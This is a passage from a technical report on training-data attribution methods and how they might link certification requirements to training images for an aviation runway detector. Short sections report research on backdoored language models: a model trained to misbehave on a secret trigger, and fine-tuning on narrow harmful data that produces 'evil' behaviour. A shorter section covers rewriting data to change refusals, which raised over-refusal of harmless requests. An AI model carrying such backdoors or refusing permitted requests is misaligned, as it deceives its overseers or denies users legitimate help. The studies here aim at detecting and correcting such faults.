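The LDS ignores the size of the predicted effects. For randomly chosen test examples, MAGIC's predicted losses were close to the real ones without any rescaling, whereas TRAK's and EK-FAC's were of the wrong order of magnitude.

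Chen and colleagues later tested MAGIC and their less compute-intensive sketches on ResNet-9 with CIFAR-10 and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from a collection of simple stories. They used 500 queries and 300 retrained models for each, and averaged the results over ten runs for the images and four for the stories. All methods within a column were tested the same way, but the columns differ in data, network and optimiser.

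| Method | Replays for 500 queries | Images, 1% removed | Images, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed | Stories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Random combinations of queries | 50 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

MAGIC's derivatives don't depend on how much of the data is removed, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.78 comes from the linear estimate. Ilyas and Engstrom saw the same decline when they removed up to 20% of the data. The decline is barely visible for the story model when these shares of the data are removed.

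The sketches are much less accurate. Even a sketch that closely reproduces the score table can rank badly. With 100 replays on the images, MAGE, which favours queries with large scores, reproduced the table with a relative error of only 0.16, but its LDS was 0.34. A company that surveyed its test set with a sketch should therefore expect poor rankings for many of the images.

Sketches could, in theory, become more accurate. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proves that a sketch can predict a model's outputs after the deletion of any chosen subset of the training data, to within any chosen error. Each halving of the error takes about four times as much computation and storage. The proof assumes that training is stable in a technical sense, an assumption Gunn checked only in a few experiments on a very small language model.

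### What an LDS means for one link

An LDS describes predictions for random subsets, but a trace link concerns one example. A result that Chen and colleagues use in designing SPELL connects the two. If effects simply add up, the correlation between predicted and true results over random subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and true effects of the individual examples. (This holds for ordinary correlation, which is close to rank correlation for sums of many effects.)

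Suppose also that the effects follow a bell curve. It is then possible to calculate how often a method puts two randomly chosen examples in the right order, which is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

for a correlation of $\rho$. After the best possible rescaling of the scores, the typical error in one score is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the standard deviation of the true effects.

| LDS | Two random examples in the right order | Typical error in one score, as a share of the standard deviation |
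|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 58% | 97% |
| 0.45 | 65% | 89% |
| 0.78 | 78% | 63% |
| 0.91 | 86% | 41% |
| 0.96 | 91% | 28% |

With an LDS of 0.25, the image that ranks first among 275 would on average have a true effect about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean. With an LDS of 0.96, it would be about 2.7. Weak scores can still help someone who plans to inspect the top 20 images, since that list will contain more influential images than a random 20, but they can't show that image 212 caused the mistake. Even at 0.96, the scores of images with small effects may have the wrong sign.

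These figures are only a guide, because real effects often include a few extreme values and duplicates break the assumption that effects are additive. But part of MAGIC's shortfall comes from removing hundreds of images at once, so its estimate for a single image may be more accurate than the table indicates.

A low LDS can also mean that individual training examples had little effect to measure. In *Traceprop*, Nautival (2026) tested several gradient-based methods on a small language model trained from scratch and obtained values between 0.58 and 0.64. On Pythia-160M, a larger model pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned to judge film reviews, no method scored above about 0.07. The estimated ceiling for any method was only 0.17, and that estimate was very uncertain. Nautival explains that a pretrained model relies mostly on what it already knows, so one fine-tuning example hardly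 matters. This can't be true of all fine-tuning, since Chen and colleagues measured over 0.99 on their story model. They held every random choice fixed, which may have kept small effects from being hidden by noise.

### Changes with the seed, the checkpoint and the method

MAGIC's accuracy hardly depends on the seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Over Chen and colleagues' ten image runs, the standard error of the LDS was only 0.004. But each LDS compares a run's scores with retrainings from the same seed, so the scores could still differ between seeds. For example, image 212 could rank first in one run and fiftieth in another, even if both sets of scores had an LDS of 0.91. Such differences are likely, because in Vary and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the variance between runs on the same images was more than three times the variance from changing the images.

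An applicant can reduce this problem by averaging scores over many runs. Ilyas and Engstrom note that if a method predicts single runs almost perfectly, its averaged scores also give almost perfect average effects. An investigator cannot, however, infer from average effects what happened in one run. Averaging MAGIC over ten seeds would take as much computing as 30 to 50 training runs for each query.

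Scores can also change with the checkpoint. Li and colleagues tested their methods throughout fine-tuning. The accuracy of influence functions stayed poor and unstable even as the model converged, while RepSim kept finding the expected examples. Investigators should therefore calculate scores for the exact parameters used on the aircraft. A checkpoint from one training pass earlier might give different scores even if the detector performs equally well.

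Different methods may disagree because they measure different things. Tailor and colleagues score examples by how much uncertainty about a prediction would increase without them. Their formula uses the trained network and the images but not the labels. If image 212 has the wrong label, a loss-based method may rank it high for that reason. Tailor and colleagues' method would give it the same score if the label were corrected and the network's parameters stayed the same. An applicant should say which quantity its scores estimate, and should choose the method before seeing which one gives the most plausible pictures.

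People can also distort scores deliberately. Gao, Hui and colleagues found that when several organisations train a shared model on data they keep to themselves, one participant can inflate its own attribution score while the model stays as accurate as before (*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, 2026). These scores measure each participant's contribution to the whole model, so the result does not directly concern scores for single images. But it means normal performance tests may not reveal distorted scores. A company that pays its data suppliers by attribution score also gives them a reason to distort the scores.

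### Where attribution is reliable

These tests suggest that attribution is unreliable on deep networks when a method estimates the effects of retraining from a finished network or a few checkpoints. The evidence covers models from image networks with tens of millions of parameters to language models with 7 billion, although some of it comes from noisy retraining or from tests without retraining. The conclusion is too broad for small models, where Basu and colleagues measured 0.87 and Nautival up to 0.64 in different tests. The results can also be read as showing that only the early methods were unreliable and that exact differentiation has solved the problem.

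The second conclusion holds for fixed, repeatable runs in which only a small, random part of the data is left out. The main evidence comes from ResNet-9, with 10 million parameters and 50,000 training images, and from language models with 92 million to about 2 billion parameters. The image network was trained from scratch, but the language-model results cover only fine-tuning, so they do not show that exact differentiation can explain what a language model learned in its original training.

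Training must also be smooth. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, no method that adds up individual scores can predict the results of retraining well otherwise. The company therefore can't expect attribution to be as accurate on a detector it has already trained in the usual way as on one whose training it designed with attribution in mind.

None of these experiments used an aviation-type perception model. ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 is the closest, but it only classifies small photographs, whereas the sign detector must also locate the sign. The larger difference is in the amount of training data, since the detector has 275 images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. With so few images, a single one may have high leverage, like the point (3,6) in the regression, and even an exact derivative would then underestimate the effect of removing it.

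For a detector this small, the company could retrain without each image in turn instead of estimating each image's effect. For a detector trained on tens of thousands of images, the company would need estimates and would have to measure their accuracy on its own network. Chen and colleagues used 300 retrained models for this. Vary and colleagues' corrections might reduce the number to a few dozen, but the company would still need to retrain without the individual images it wanted to cite as causes, because an LDS does not test any single attribution score.

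## Building a trace from a requirement to training examples

An attribution score links a training example to a behavior of the trained network. A trace link in DO-178C starts at a requirement, and no attribution method takes a requirement as input. An engineer needs a query that shows how well the network meets the requirement to get from that requirement to a set of scores. The engineer also needs a record of the training examples developers collected for that requirement, to compare with the highest-scoring examples. The published proposals mostly concern this record.

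### Proposals for linking requirements to data

In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) propose that a network's training data, architecture and learning configuration (the loss, learning rate, random seeds and so on) take over the role of low-level requirements. They argue that developers use neural networks for tasks that nobody has managed to break down into steps, because otherwise engineers could write the steps as code. A deep-learning program instead produces the network from those three inputs.

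The next task is to link the data to the requirements above it. Aravantinos and Diehl give the example "The function shall recognize obstacles in urban context". Every picture in the data set would be urban and would link to this requirement, so the links would not justify any particular picture. They add a "domain coverage model", which divides the requirement's domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each picture links to a part, and each part links to the requirement. The division is too coarse to be useful if too many pictures link to one part, and too fine for the data to cover if too few do. Aravantinos and Diehl let the developers set these limits and revise the model after collecting the data.

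They also considered computed influence, linking each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. They rejected this as "irrelevant in practice" because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron, so a reviewer could not understand the link. This is a good objection to tracing weights, but it has less force against attributing behaviour, because a reviewer can understand a misplaced runway corner and a training picture without understanding the weights.

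Aravantinos and Diehl would instead trace the engineers' decisions. Each new version of the network links to the previous version and to its score on a quality metric, so a reviewer can check that every change was an improvement. They admit that a developer could deliver only the last version and claim it was the first attempt.

The SAFECOMP conference on computer safety rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the reviews with it. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil its requirements. The same objection applies to any chain of records that ends at the training data. Aviation has nevertheless adopted similar steps. The W-shaped process in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) includes an independent check that the data sets correspond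 to the requirements. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) focuses on producing data whose features match the intended function and its operating environment.

Gariel and colleagues at the company Xwing built tools that track requirements, data, software, training and test results together. Their network detects other aircraft in camera images. Every image has a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and every set of labels has a version number. When training starts, the tools record the versions of the code, data, software libraries, GPUs and drivers, so the company can reproduce the model byte for byte. Each image also has attributes such as the time of day and the distance to the other aircraft.

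Gariel and colleagues trained their model on 724 images and tested it on 379. Average precision, which reflects both missed and false detections, was 79% overall and higher at close range than at long range. With these records, an engineer could link a requirement for detection at 1,200 metres to the test results for that range and to the training images taken there. The records would not show whether those images affected the results, because the framework does not calculate influence. Exact reproduction would make it easy to test this by retraining without them.

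*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, by Durand, Dubois and Moss, contains the most direct call for linking training data to requirements. Training sets a network's parameters from data, so to trace a parameter to a requirement, "that data itself should be mapped to the requirements". Later, however, they argue that certification mainly needs traceability of the finished model and the test set. They consider tracing the training data good practice but say it might be less critical, partly because developers could design many different models from the same data.

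Durand and colleagues therefore also rely on documentation, and they treat the network as a black box and estimate its failure rate. In their example, a runway detector is allowed to miss the runway in at most 1 approach in 10,000, but they estimate that it misses 58 in 10,000. They stopped the analysis early to show how an applicant could respond to such a result, for example by switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway. They also point out that the same data can produce many models, which is a good reason not to rely on data records alone. It is also an argument for attribution, which can start from the particular model that the company wants to certify.

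### An illustrative trace for a runway detector

The trace in this example is invented. The system comes from the visual landing use case in Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, and the training details come from the runway detector of Durand and colleagues. The use case describes a product from the Swiss company Daedalean that guides small aircraft to hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility, using a forward-looking camera as its only external sensor. Neural networks find the runway in the image and work out its geometry, and conventional software does the rest. EASA notes that the projects behind the use case did not explicitly capture complete requirements, so requirement R7 is invented too.

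| Step | Runway detector | The engineer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | R7: Between 1 and 2 nautical miles from the runway, the largest corner error exceeds 4 pixels in at most 1% of the frames of an approach. | How to make the requirement measurable |
| ODD conditions | Distance, glide slope, time of day, weather, brightness | How finely to divide each range |
| Query | Smoothed share of frames over the limit, on approaches in low sun | Which number, and which frames |
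| Attribution scores | Effect of each training flight on the query | Which method, and whether to score images or flights |
| Highest-scoring examples | Flight 31 | How many examples, or what threshold |
| Labels and source records | Corner labels, labelling batch, camera, checksum | What would confirm the link |

R7 constrains the distribution of errors over a sequence of frames, which is the form of requirement the use case suggests. Suppose the detector meets R7 in most conditions but fails it in low sun.

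The use case's operating parameters also include altitude, lateral deviation and contrast, which the example leaves out. Four bands of distance and three bands for each of the other four parameters in the table make 324 cells. Durand and colleagues' 28,442 training images would average about 88 per cell, but 23,442 of them came from only 45 flights, or about 520 images per flight, and the rest are synthetic. All the images in a cell could therefore show the same runway on the same afternoon, so the engineer should count flights as well as images.

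**Choosing the query.** The obvious query for R7 is the share of frames in which the error exceeds 4 pixels. This works if the company retrains the detector, but it fails with gradient-based methods. A tiny change in the parameters usually moves no frame across the limit, so the gradient is zero and every training image gets a score of zero. The engineer can replace the sharp limit with a smooth one:

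$$\phi(\theta) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sigma\!\left(\frac{e_t(\theta) - 4}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Here $e_t$ is the largest corner error in frame $t$, $T$ is the number of frames, and $s$ sets how gradual the limit is. Another possible query is the mean squared error. The two queries give very different weights to the same three frames:

| Error in the frame | Share of the weight, smoothed limit with $s = 1$ | Share of the weight, mean squared error |
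|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 35% | 11% |
| 5 pixels | 65% | 26% |
| 12 pixels | 0.1% | 63% |

The smoothed limit is closer to the wording of R7, but it gives the worst frame almost no weight, because a small improvement there would not bring the error under 4 pixels. An engineer should use the squared error, or query that frame alone, to find what caused the 12-pixel error, and use the smoothed limit to find which data would bring the detector into compliance. These queries may lead to different training images, so the trace has to record which one the engineer used and why.

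Query frames should come from the validation set or new flights, because correcting the training images that score highest for a failing test frame could invalidate the test set. Durand and colleagues keep the test set with a separate team, which may describe failures to the developers only in general terms.

**Calculating the scores.** Consecutive frames from one landing are near-duplicates, so scoring whole flights makes more sense than scoring single frames. With 45 flights, the company could retrain the model without each one in turn.

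Two details of Durand and colleagues' training would complicate the trace. Their detector started from a network already trained on everyday photographs, and the scores would not cover those photographs. The training program also randomly added artificial fog, rain, snow and sun flare to images. The detector may therefore have learned about glare from an image tagged "clear sky", and the company would need a log of these changes to link the image to the right condition.

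**Setting the threshold.** An engineer could compare each example's effect with the variation between training runs that Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe, by repeating the training with several seeds and accepting a link only if the average effect is too large to be due to chance. This is better than taking the ten highest-scoring examples, because that list would have ten entries even if none of them mattered.

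Even then, scoring more candidates tends to create more false links. If the rule wrongly accepts 5% of the examples that have no effect, and hardly any example has a real effect, scoring all 28,442 images would create about 1,400 false links, while scoring 45 flights would create about two. A stricter rule would remove most of the false links but also some real ones.

The engineer must also choose which sign of influence to look for. Examples that raised the query's value help explain why the detector breaks R7 in low sun, while those that lowered it are better candidates for a list of the data that implements R7.

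**Checking the labels and sources.** In the use case, labellers mark the four corners of the runway in every image, and the developers record checksums, sources and every conversion. Suppose flight 31 has the highest score. Its images show a runway under an overcast sky at midday, and the records show that one contractor labelled them all in a single batch. The contractor marked the end of the pavement instead of the start of the runway, and the detector makes the same mistake in low sun, when glare hides the painted markings.

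The company's records would link the low-sun condition only to flights in low sun, so they would not have led the engineer to flight 31. The engineer found it through the scores, but the explanation is still a guess. To confirm the explanation, the company would have to correct the labels, retrain the model and measure R7 again.

To show which part of an image mattered, Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, take the most influential training images for a test image and highlight the regions responsible. They used ResNet-18, a common image network, and everyday photographs of 20 kinds of object. In the examples they show, the highlighted regions contain the same object as the test image. In the runway trace, such a map might show whether the influence came from the end of the pavement or from the field beside it. However, Kowal and colleagues report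 that Bacha and George also observed that the most influential images for vision models are often outliers, so an engineer may find atypical images at the top of the list.

### Concept influence

R7 concerns many approaches, but a query on a few frames may rank training images highly merely because they resemble those frames. Kowal and colleagues address this problem in language models. In one of their examples, a model gave violent advice about revenge in an answer that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. When they grouped the training data by topic, ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences highly. Their method, concept influence, instead ranked topics such as oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highly.

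Concept influence keeps the influence function and changes the query. A network passes information between its layers as long lists of numbers called activations, and some directions in the space of activations correspond to ideas that people can recognise. If $v$ is such a direction and $a_\ell(x; \theta)$ is the activation of layer $\ell$ for a test input $x$, the new query is

$$\phi_v(\theta) = v^\top a_\ell(x; \theta),$$

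which measures how strongly the concept is present. The direction can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that recognises the concept from the activations. It can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

Kowal and colleagues tested concept influence on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B with four fine-tuning data sets. Half of each data set was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or faulty arithmetic. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers ranked the examples by their influence on the concept "evil" or "sycophancy", removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, retrained, and had another language model judge the result. For the "evil" trait in Qwen, concept influence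 gave the best results on all four data sets. On the insecure code data set, training on all the data produced an evil score of about 1%, while training on a subset chosen by influence produced one about ten times as high.

The two kinds of query did not select the same data. Outside the medical data set, the scores from concept influence and ordinary influence functions had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45. The number of test answers mattered less than the kind of query in these experiments, since using five answers instead of one made little difference.

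A much simpler method, the vector filter, just measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for concept influence and 1,161 for ordinary influence functions. It sometimes failed when the training data was unlike the test, as with the faulty arithmetic, but it did best on a real collection of conversations:

| Training data for Qwen2-7B | Evil score | Score for following instructions |
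|---|---|---|
| None of the conversations | 0.5 | 38 |
| All of the conversations | 2.3 | 67 |
| The safest 5%, according to the vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

Kowal and colleagues also trained a very small model to misbehave whenever a secret trigger appeared. Without using knowledge of the trigger, they found the internal features that this training had added. They then attributed those features to the training examples, and the resulting ranking separated the harmful examples from the rest with an average precision of about 0.95. An applicant might use the same approach to look for a behaviour that nobody has specified.

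Concept influence brings the trace somewhat closer to a requirement, because an engineer can define a concept before any failure occurs. For example, a company could train a probe to recognise when the runway detector is processing an image of a taxiway, and then find the training images that shaped how the detector distinguishes taxiways from runways. But R7 is about an error in pixels, and a direction that represents "runway" does not measure how accurately the detector places the corners. The company would also have to verify another link in the trace by showing that the direction affects the detector's output. Kowal and colleagues tested only language models and leave models that also handle images to future work.

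### Mechanistic data attribution

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, trace a part of the network itself to the training data. The user makes three choices: a metric for finding a part with a recognisable job, the set of parameters $\theta_{\text{sub}}$ that belong to it, and a probe function $f$ that measures how well it does the job. The score is an influence function that covers only those parameters:

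$$I(z_i) = -\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} f^\top \, H_{\text{sub}}^{-1} \, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} \ell(z_i, \theta).$$

Their main example is the induction head, a component of a language model that continues repeated patterns. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head makes "B" more likely to come next. The probe function measures how strongly the head promotes the correct next word in random sequences that repeat.

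Chen, Luo and Pan trained four small language models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For the smallest, they scored all 1,024,000 text samples from the period when the induction head formed and selected the top 100,000. Retraining without these samples slowed the head's development, and adding extra copies sped it up. Removing or copying random samples had almost no effect. The highest-scoring samples, such as XML files and LaTeX documents, were full of repetition. Control samples with the same repeated word pairs and triples had a weaker effect, so repetition alone does not explain the result.

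A language model then described the patterns in the top 2,000 samples and wrote programs to generate similar text. By the end of the period, this synthetic text had raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16%. Engineers could collect data for a requirement in a similar way, by finding which images build a useful component and then photographing or simulating more like them.

Tracing takes a moderate amount of computing: 11.6 GPU-hours for the smallest model and 384 for a model with 7 billion parameters. Chen, Luo and Pan only inspected the top samples for the larger model and did not retrain it. They also give a few examples for sparse-autoencoder features, again without retraining.

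This method partly answers Aravantinos and Diehl's objection that nobody can interpret what a neuron does. A component with a known job resembles a function in ordinary code, and its probe function resembles a test of a low-level requirement. If the runway detector had a component that located the painted markings at the start of the runway, an engineer could write a requirement for that component and trace the requirement to training images. But someone would first have to find such a component and show that the detector depends on it. A link to one head also might not hold after retraining, because components can change roles. In the largest of the four models, some heads stopped acting as induction heads during the experiments while others became stronger. The scores also leave out indirect effects, in which an example changes an earlier component that the head relies on.

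The results also show that choosing a threshold is hard. The top 10% of samples accounted for at most half of the total positive influence, so a list of them would omit at least half of it. Models trained without the high-scoring samples eventually reached similar induction scores, although Chen, Luo and Pan describe those samples as necessary for the head's development. The head kept developing even when they masked 95% of the samples during part of training. A list of the top samples therefore identifies the samples that made the head form sooner. If the runway detector behaved the same way, a company could delete every image on such a list, train for longer, and end up with the same component.

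## What attribution has achieved in finding and correcting faulty data

An inaccurate attribution score can still be useful if it helps an engineer find faulty data sooner than another method would. Researchers have tested this on wrong labels, robot demonstrations and unwanted answers from language models.

### Wrong labels

To look for wrong labels, researchers usually calculate each example's self-influence, which is its influence on its own loss:

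$$\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i, \theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i, \theta).$$

An example's self-influence estimates how much the model's loss on that example would rise if the model had trained without it. Mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence because the rest of the data supports a different label.

Ranking examples by their loss is simpler, but it can miss an error that has distorted the model. Suppose that (3,6) in the three-point regression is a recording error for (3,3). The error pulls the fitted line towards (3,6), so that point's loss is only 1.15, while the correct point (2,2) has a loss of 1.65. An engineer who checked the point with the highest loss would therefore check (2,2) instead of the faulty point. Self-influence correctly ranks (3,6) higher, at 1.48 compared with 0.94 for (2,2).

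In 2017, Koh and Liang tested whether influence functions could help find mislabeled emails in a spam dataset. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, trained a logistic regression classifier, and simulated a person checking emails in order of self-influence and correcting the flipped labels. Over 40 repetitions, this found the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first or checking at random. Influence functions suit logistic regression much better than they suit deep networks.

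The advantage is less clear for neural networks. Nautiyal planted wrong labels and scored several rankings by AUC, the probability that a mislabelled example ranks above a correctly labelled one.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Self-influence without curvature | 0.795 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.795 |
| Self-influence with TRAK's curvature matrix | 0.781 |
| Loss | 0.705 |
| Random order | 0.486 |

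The top two are equal by definition, since multiplying a gradient by itself gives its squared length. Self-influence beat the loss, but a company could therefore get the same ranking from the size of each gradient, without attribution software.

Results also depend on the data and the method. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), influence functions found over 90% of the wrong labels in handwritten digits, with less than 1% false alarms, but separated right from wrong labels much less clearly on chest X-rays. *f-INE* (2025) introduces a method that accounts for variation between training runs. With 20% of the digits mislabeled, it found on average 13.85% more of the wrong labels than TRAK and 3.83% more than influence functions, but hardly more than the older TracIn.

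Training data can also have faults other than wrong labels. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, compared self-influence with three ways of adding up an example's influence on a clean validation set. Self-influence worked well when more than 10% of the labels were wrong at random. None of the four signals could find anomalies, such as corrupted images or images from an unrelated collection. A company using them to look for pictures from a camera with a loose lens would probably find few.

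Several good methods for finding wrong labels need no gradients. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared methods that use only the network's outputs. The most reliable one, which needs no additional training, averages the predicted probabilities over the training run and compares the labelled class with the most probable other class. Confident learning, a popular alternative, judges each label with a model that did not train on that example. According to *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024), confident learning matches or beats SimiFeat, a method that compares each example with its nearest neighbours. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), confident learning had an AUC of 0.967 to 0.998 on CIFAR-10, but it needed four additional training runs.

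Confident learning does much worse on some real mistakes. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), reviewers checked all 40,000 test pages in a collection of scanned documents and judged 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful. With its default settings, confident learning found less than a quarter of those labels. High scores on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence that a method would find most of the errors in a company's runway pictures.

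Any of these searches could support EASA's objective DM-02-SL, on label quality, and the data verification under DM-07. A company that wants to clean its whole data set should start with the methods that need less computation. Attribution is more useful after a failure, because it can estimate which of the wrong labels contributed to it. Loss ranking and confident learning don't provide that estimate.

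### Demonstrations for robots

Many robots learn by imitating a person who demonstrates a task many times. A network called a policy learns to choose similar movements based on what the robot's cameras and sensors record. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to choose which demonstrations to keep or add.

Their query is the policy's average result, counting a success as +1 and a failure as −1. They let the robot attempt the task $m$ times and score each demonstration $\xi$ as

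$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{R_j}{H} \sum_{a' \in \tau_j} \sum_{a \in \xi} I(a, a').$$

Here $\tau_j$ is attempt $j$, $R_j$ is its result, and $H$ is the number of steps. $I(a, a')$ is the influence of the demonstrated action $a$ on how likely the policy was to choose action $a'$ in the attempt. A demonstration's score rises if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely, and falls if it made the actions in failed attempts more likely.

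The runway requirement R7 needed a smoothed query because a pass-or-fail result has no useful gradient. Agia and colleagues avoid this problem because their policy's actions are sampled at random, with probabilities that change smoothly with the parameters. A runway detector produces one fixed output per image, so their solution would not carry over directly.

Tests of the method covered three simulated tasks and three tasks with a real robot arm. In simulation, policies trained on demonstrations selected by influence did as well as or better than those trained on demonstrations selected by DemInf, a method that favours varied but predictable demonstrations. DemInf had chosen the demonstrations that people rated highest, so human ratings were an imperfect guide to what helped the robot. When the real arm had to tie a knot in a rope, selection by influence raised its success rate by 38% on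 average.

The benefit varied between tasks. In one simulated task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough to reach the best performance, while in another, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Scoring the demonstrations takes about as much computing as training the policy.

*ATHENA* (2026) extends the approach to larger models that combine vision, language and action. *TUCO* (2026) applies it to simulated demonstrations, using a real robot's successful attempts to choose among them. A company that wants to supplement its flight images with simulator pictures faces a similar problem.

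In EASA's process, this use would support DM-01, on identifying and collecting data. But a selection that improves average performance could remove the only examples of a rare condition, so a company would have to recheck under DM-07 that the remaining data covers the ODD.

### Explaining a failure after it has happened

Two of the tasks with the real arm resemble an investigation. In one, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally if not. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulling occurred more often in front of a white background. In Agia and colleagues' tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and it succeeded in only 44% of attempts. A sign detector that relies on dark grass has the same kind of fault.

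The influence scores pointed to the demonstrations of horizontal pulling in front of a white background. After Agia and colleagues removed the half of the demonstrations that their method ranked lowest and retrained the policy, its success rate rose by 40 percentage points to 84%. With 25 attempts per policy, the margin of error on this improvement is about 24 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A competing method, which learns to tell successful attempts from failed ones, apparently attributed the failures to the book on top instead of the background.

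In the other task, the robot had to push a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations it slid the bin, and in the rest it first lifted the bin into position. Agia and colleagues then secretly changed the weight distribution inside the bin, and the robot, which always tried to slide it, failed every time. When they used influence scores to choose the data, the success rate rose to between 84% and 88%. The sliding demonstrations had all succeeded with the original bin, so they were not faulty. The scores showed which data led to the failed behaviour, but an investigator would have had to examine the bin to discover why sliding no longer worked.

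Koh and Liang had reported a similar case with hospital records. From a training set of about 20,000 patients, they removed 20 of the 24 children, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital. The resulting model wrongly classified many other children. For one of these errors, picked at random, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients was much less helpful, because 14 of the 127 input features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child.

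In all three cases the researchers had created the cause themselves, so they could check the explanation. Real failures may have several causes, or none in the training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) nevertheless presents the method as a way to trace failures during deployment to particular demonstrations.

The recordings that EASA requires under EXP-09 could supply the failed cases for such an analysis, but an accident usually provides one recording. Agia and colleagues used 25 attempts for each real task, and in simulation their rankings became stable only after 25 to 100 attempts. Investigators would probably have to reproduce the failure in tests before relying on the scores.

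### Whether correcting the data corrects the behaviour

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deleting influential examples, giving them more weight, and rewriting them. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on pairs of instructions and responses. They wanted to change the models' abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

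Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by their influence on abstention and chose 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. According to the scores, the "helpful" examples at one end strengthened abstention and the "harmful" ones at the other end weakened it. The researchers then changed one group at a time and retrained the model with the data in the same order. For comparison, they made the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

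Deleting examples or doubling their weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of those predicted. Other weights produced no clearer pattern. Rewriting the examples worked much better. Luo and colleagues kept each instruction but replaced its response with a refusal to answer. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model then declined.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
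|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48 | 48 | 56 | 63 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42 | 47 | 63 | 49 |
| OLMo2-7B | 47 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

Influence scores clearly helped to choose which examples to rewrite. In a further test on OLMo2-1B, choosing examples by influence score led to larger lasting changes than choosing them by TRAK, gradient size or loss. But the models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions, and most models also declined more questions they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, rewriting the "harmful" examples lowered the share of refusals that were justified from 77% to 68%.

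A similar test on refusing dangerous requests had a larger side effect. Rewriting the "helpful" examples raised OLMo2-7B's score on one set of harmful requests from 0.79 to 0.88, but its score on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous fell from 0.52 to 0.25. The choice of examples also does not always matter much. When Luo and colleagues instead rewrote responses to encourage compliance, using random examples lowered the score on harmful requests almost as much as using the "helpful" ones (to 0.35, against 0.33).

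The study gives a company a reason to correct a wrong label instead of deleting the image. Deleting the image may change little if the model learns the same thing from other images, while correcting the label gives the model the right answer to learn from. This also fits the earlier formula for a corrected label, which uses the difference between two gradients. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with the new responses, the scores of the "harmful" examples changed sign.

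Improvement after rewriting the traced examples is weaker evidence that those examples caused the original behaviour. If they had been the main cause, deleting them should have had a clearer effect. Rewriting also adds new information, so it can improve a model even if its fault came from elsewhere. If a company corrected the labels from flight 31 and the runway detector then passed its LM-10 tests, this would not prove that those labels had caused the failure. The rewriting would fall under DM-02-SL.

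Deletion can also fail because it removes too much. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, recount an example from *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which is about reducing toxic language in models. Deleting the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. *IF-GUIDE* then identified small groups of influential words and discouraged the model from learning them during training, which reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency. For images, the equivalent would be to correct one corner label or mask part of a picture instead of discarding all the images from a flight.

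### Traceprop and data lineage

An engineer who has found an influential example still needs to know where it came from. Nautiyal's software, Traceprop, stores the information for both steps while the model trains. It works as follows:

1. During each training step, the software records the inputs of selected layers and the gradients at their outputs.
2. It compresses both with small random matrices and stores the result for each example. It also collects the statistics for a K-FAC approximation of the curvature.
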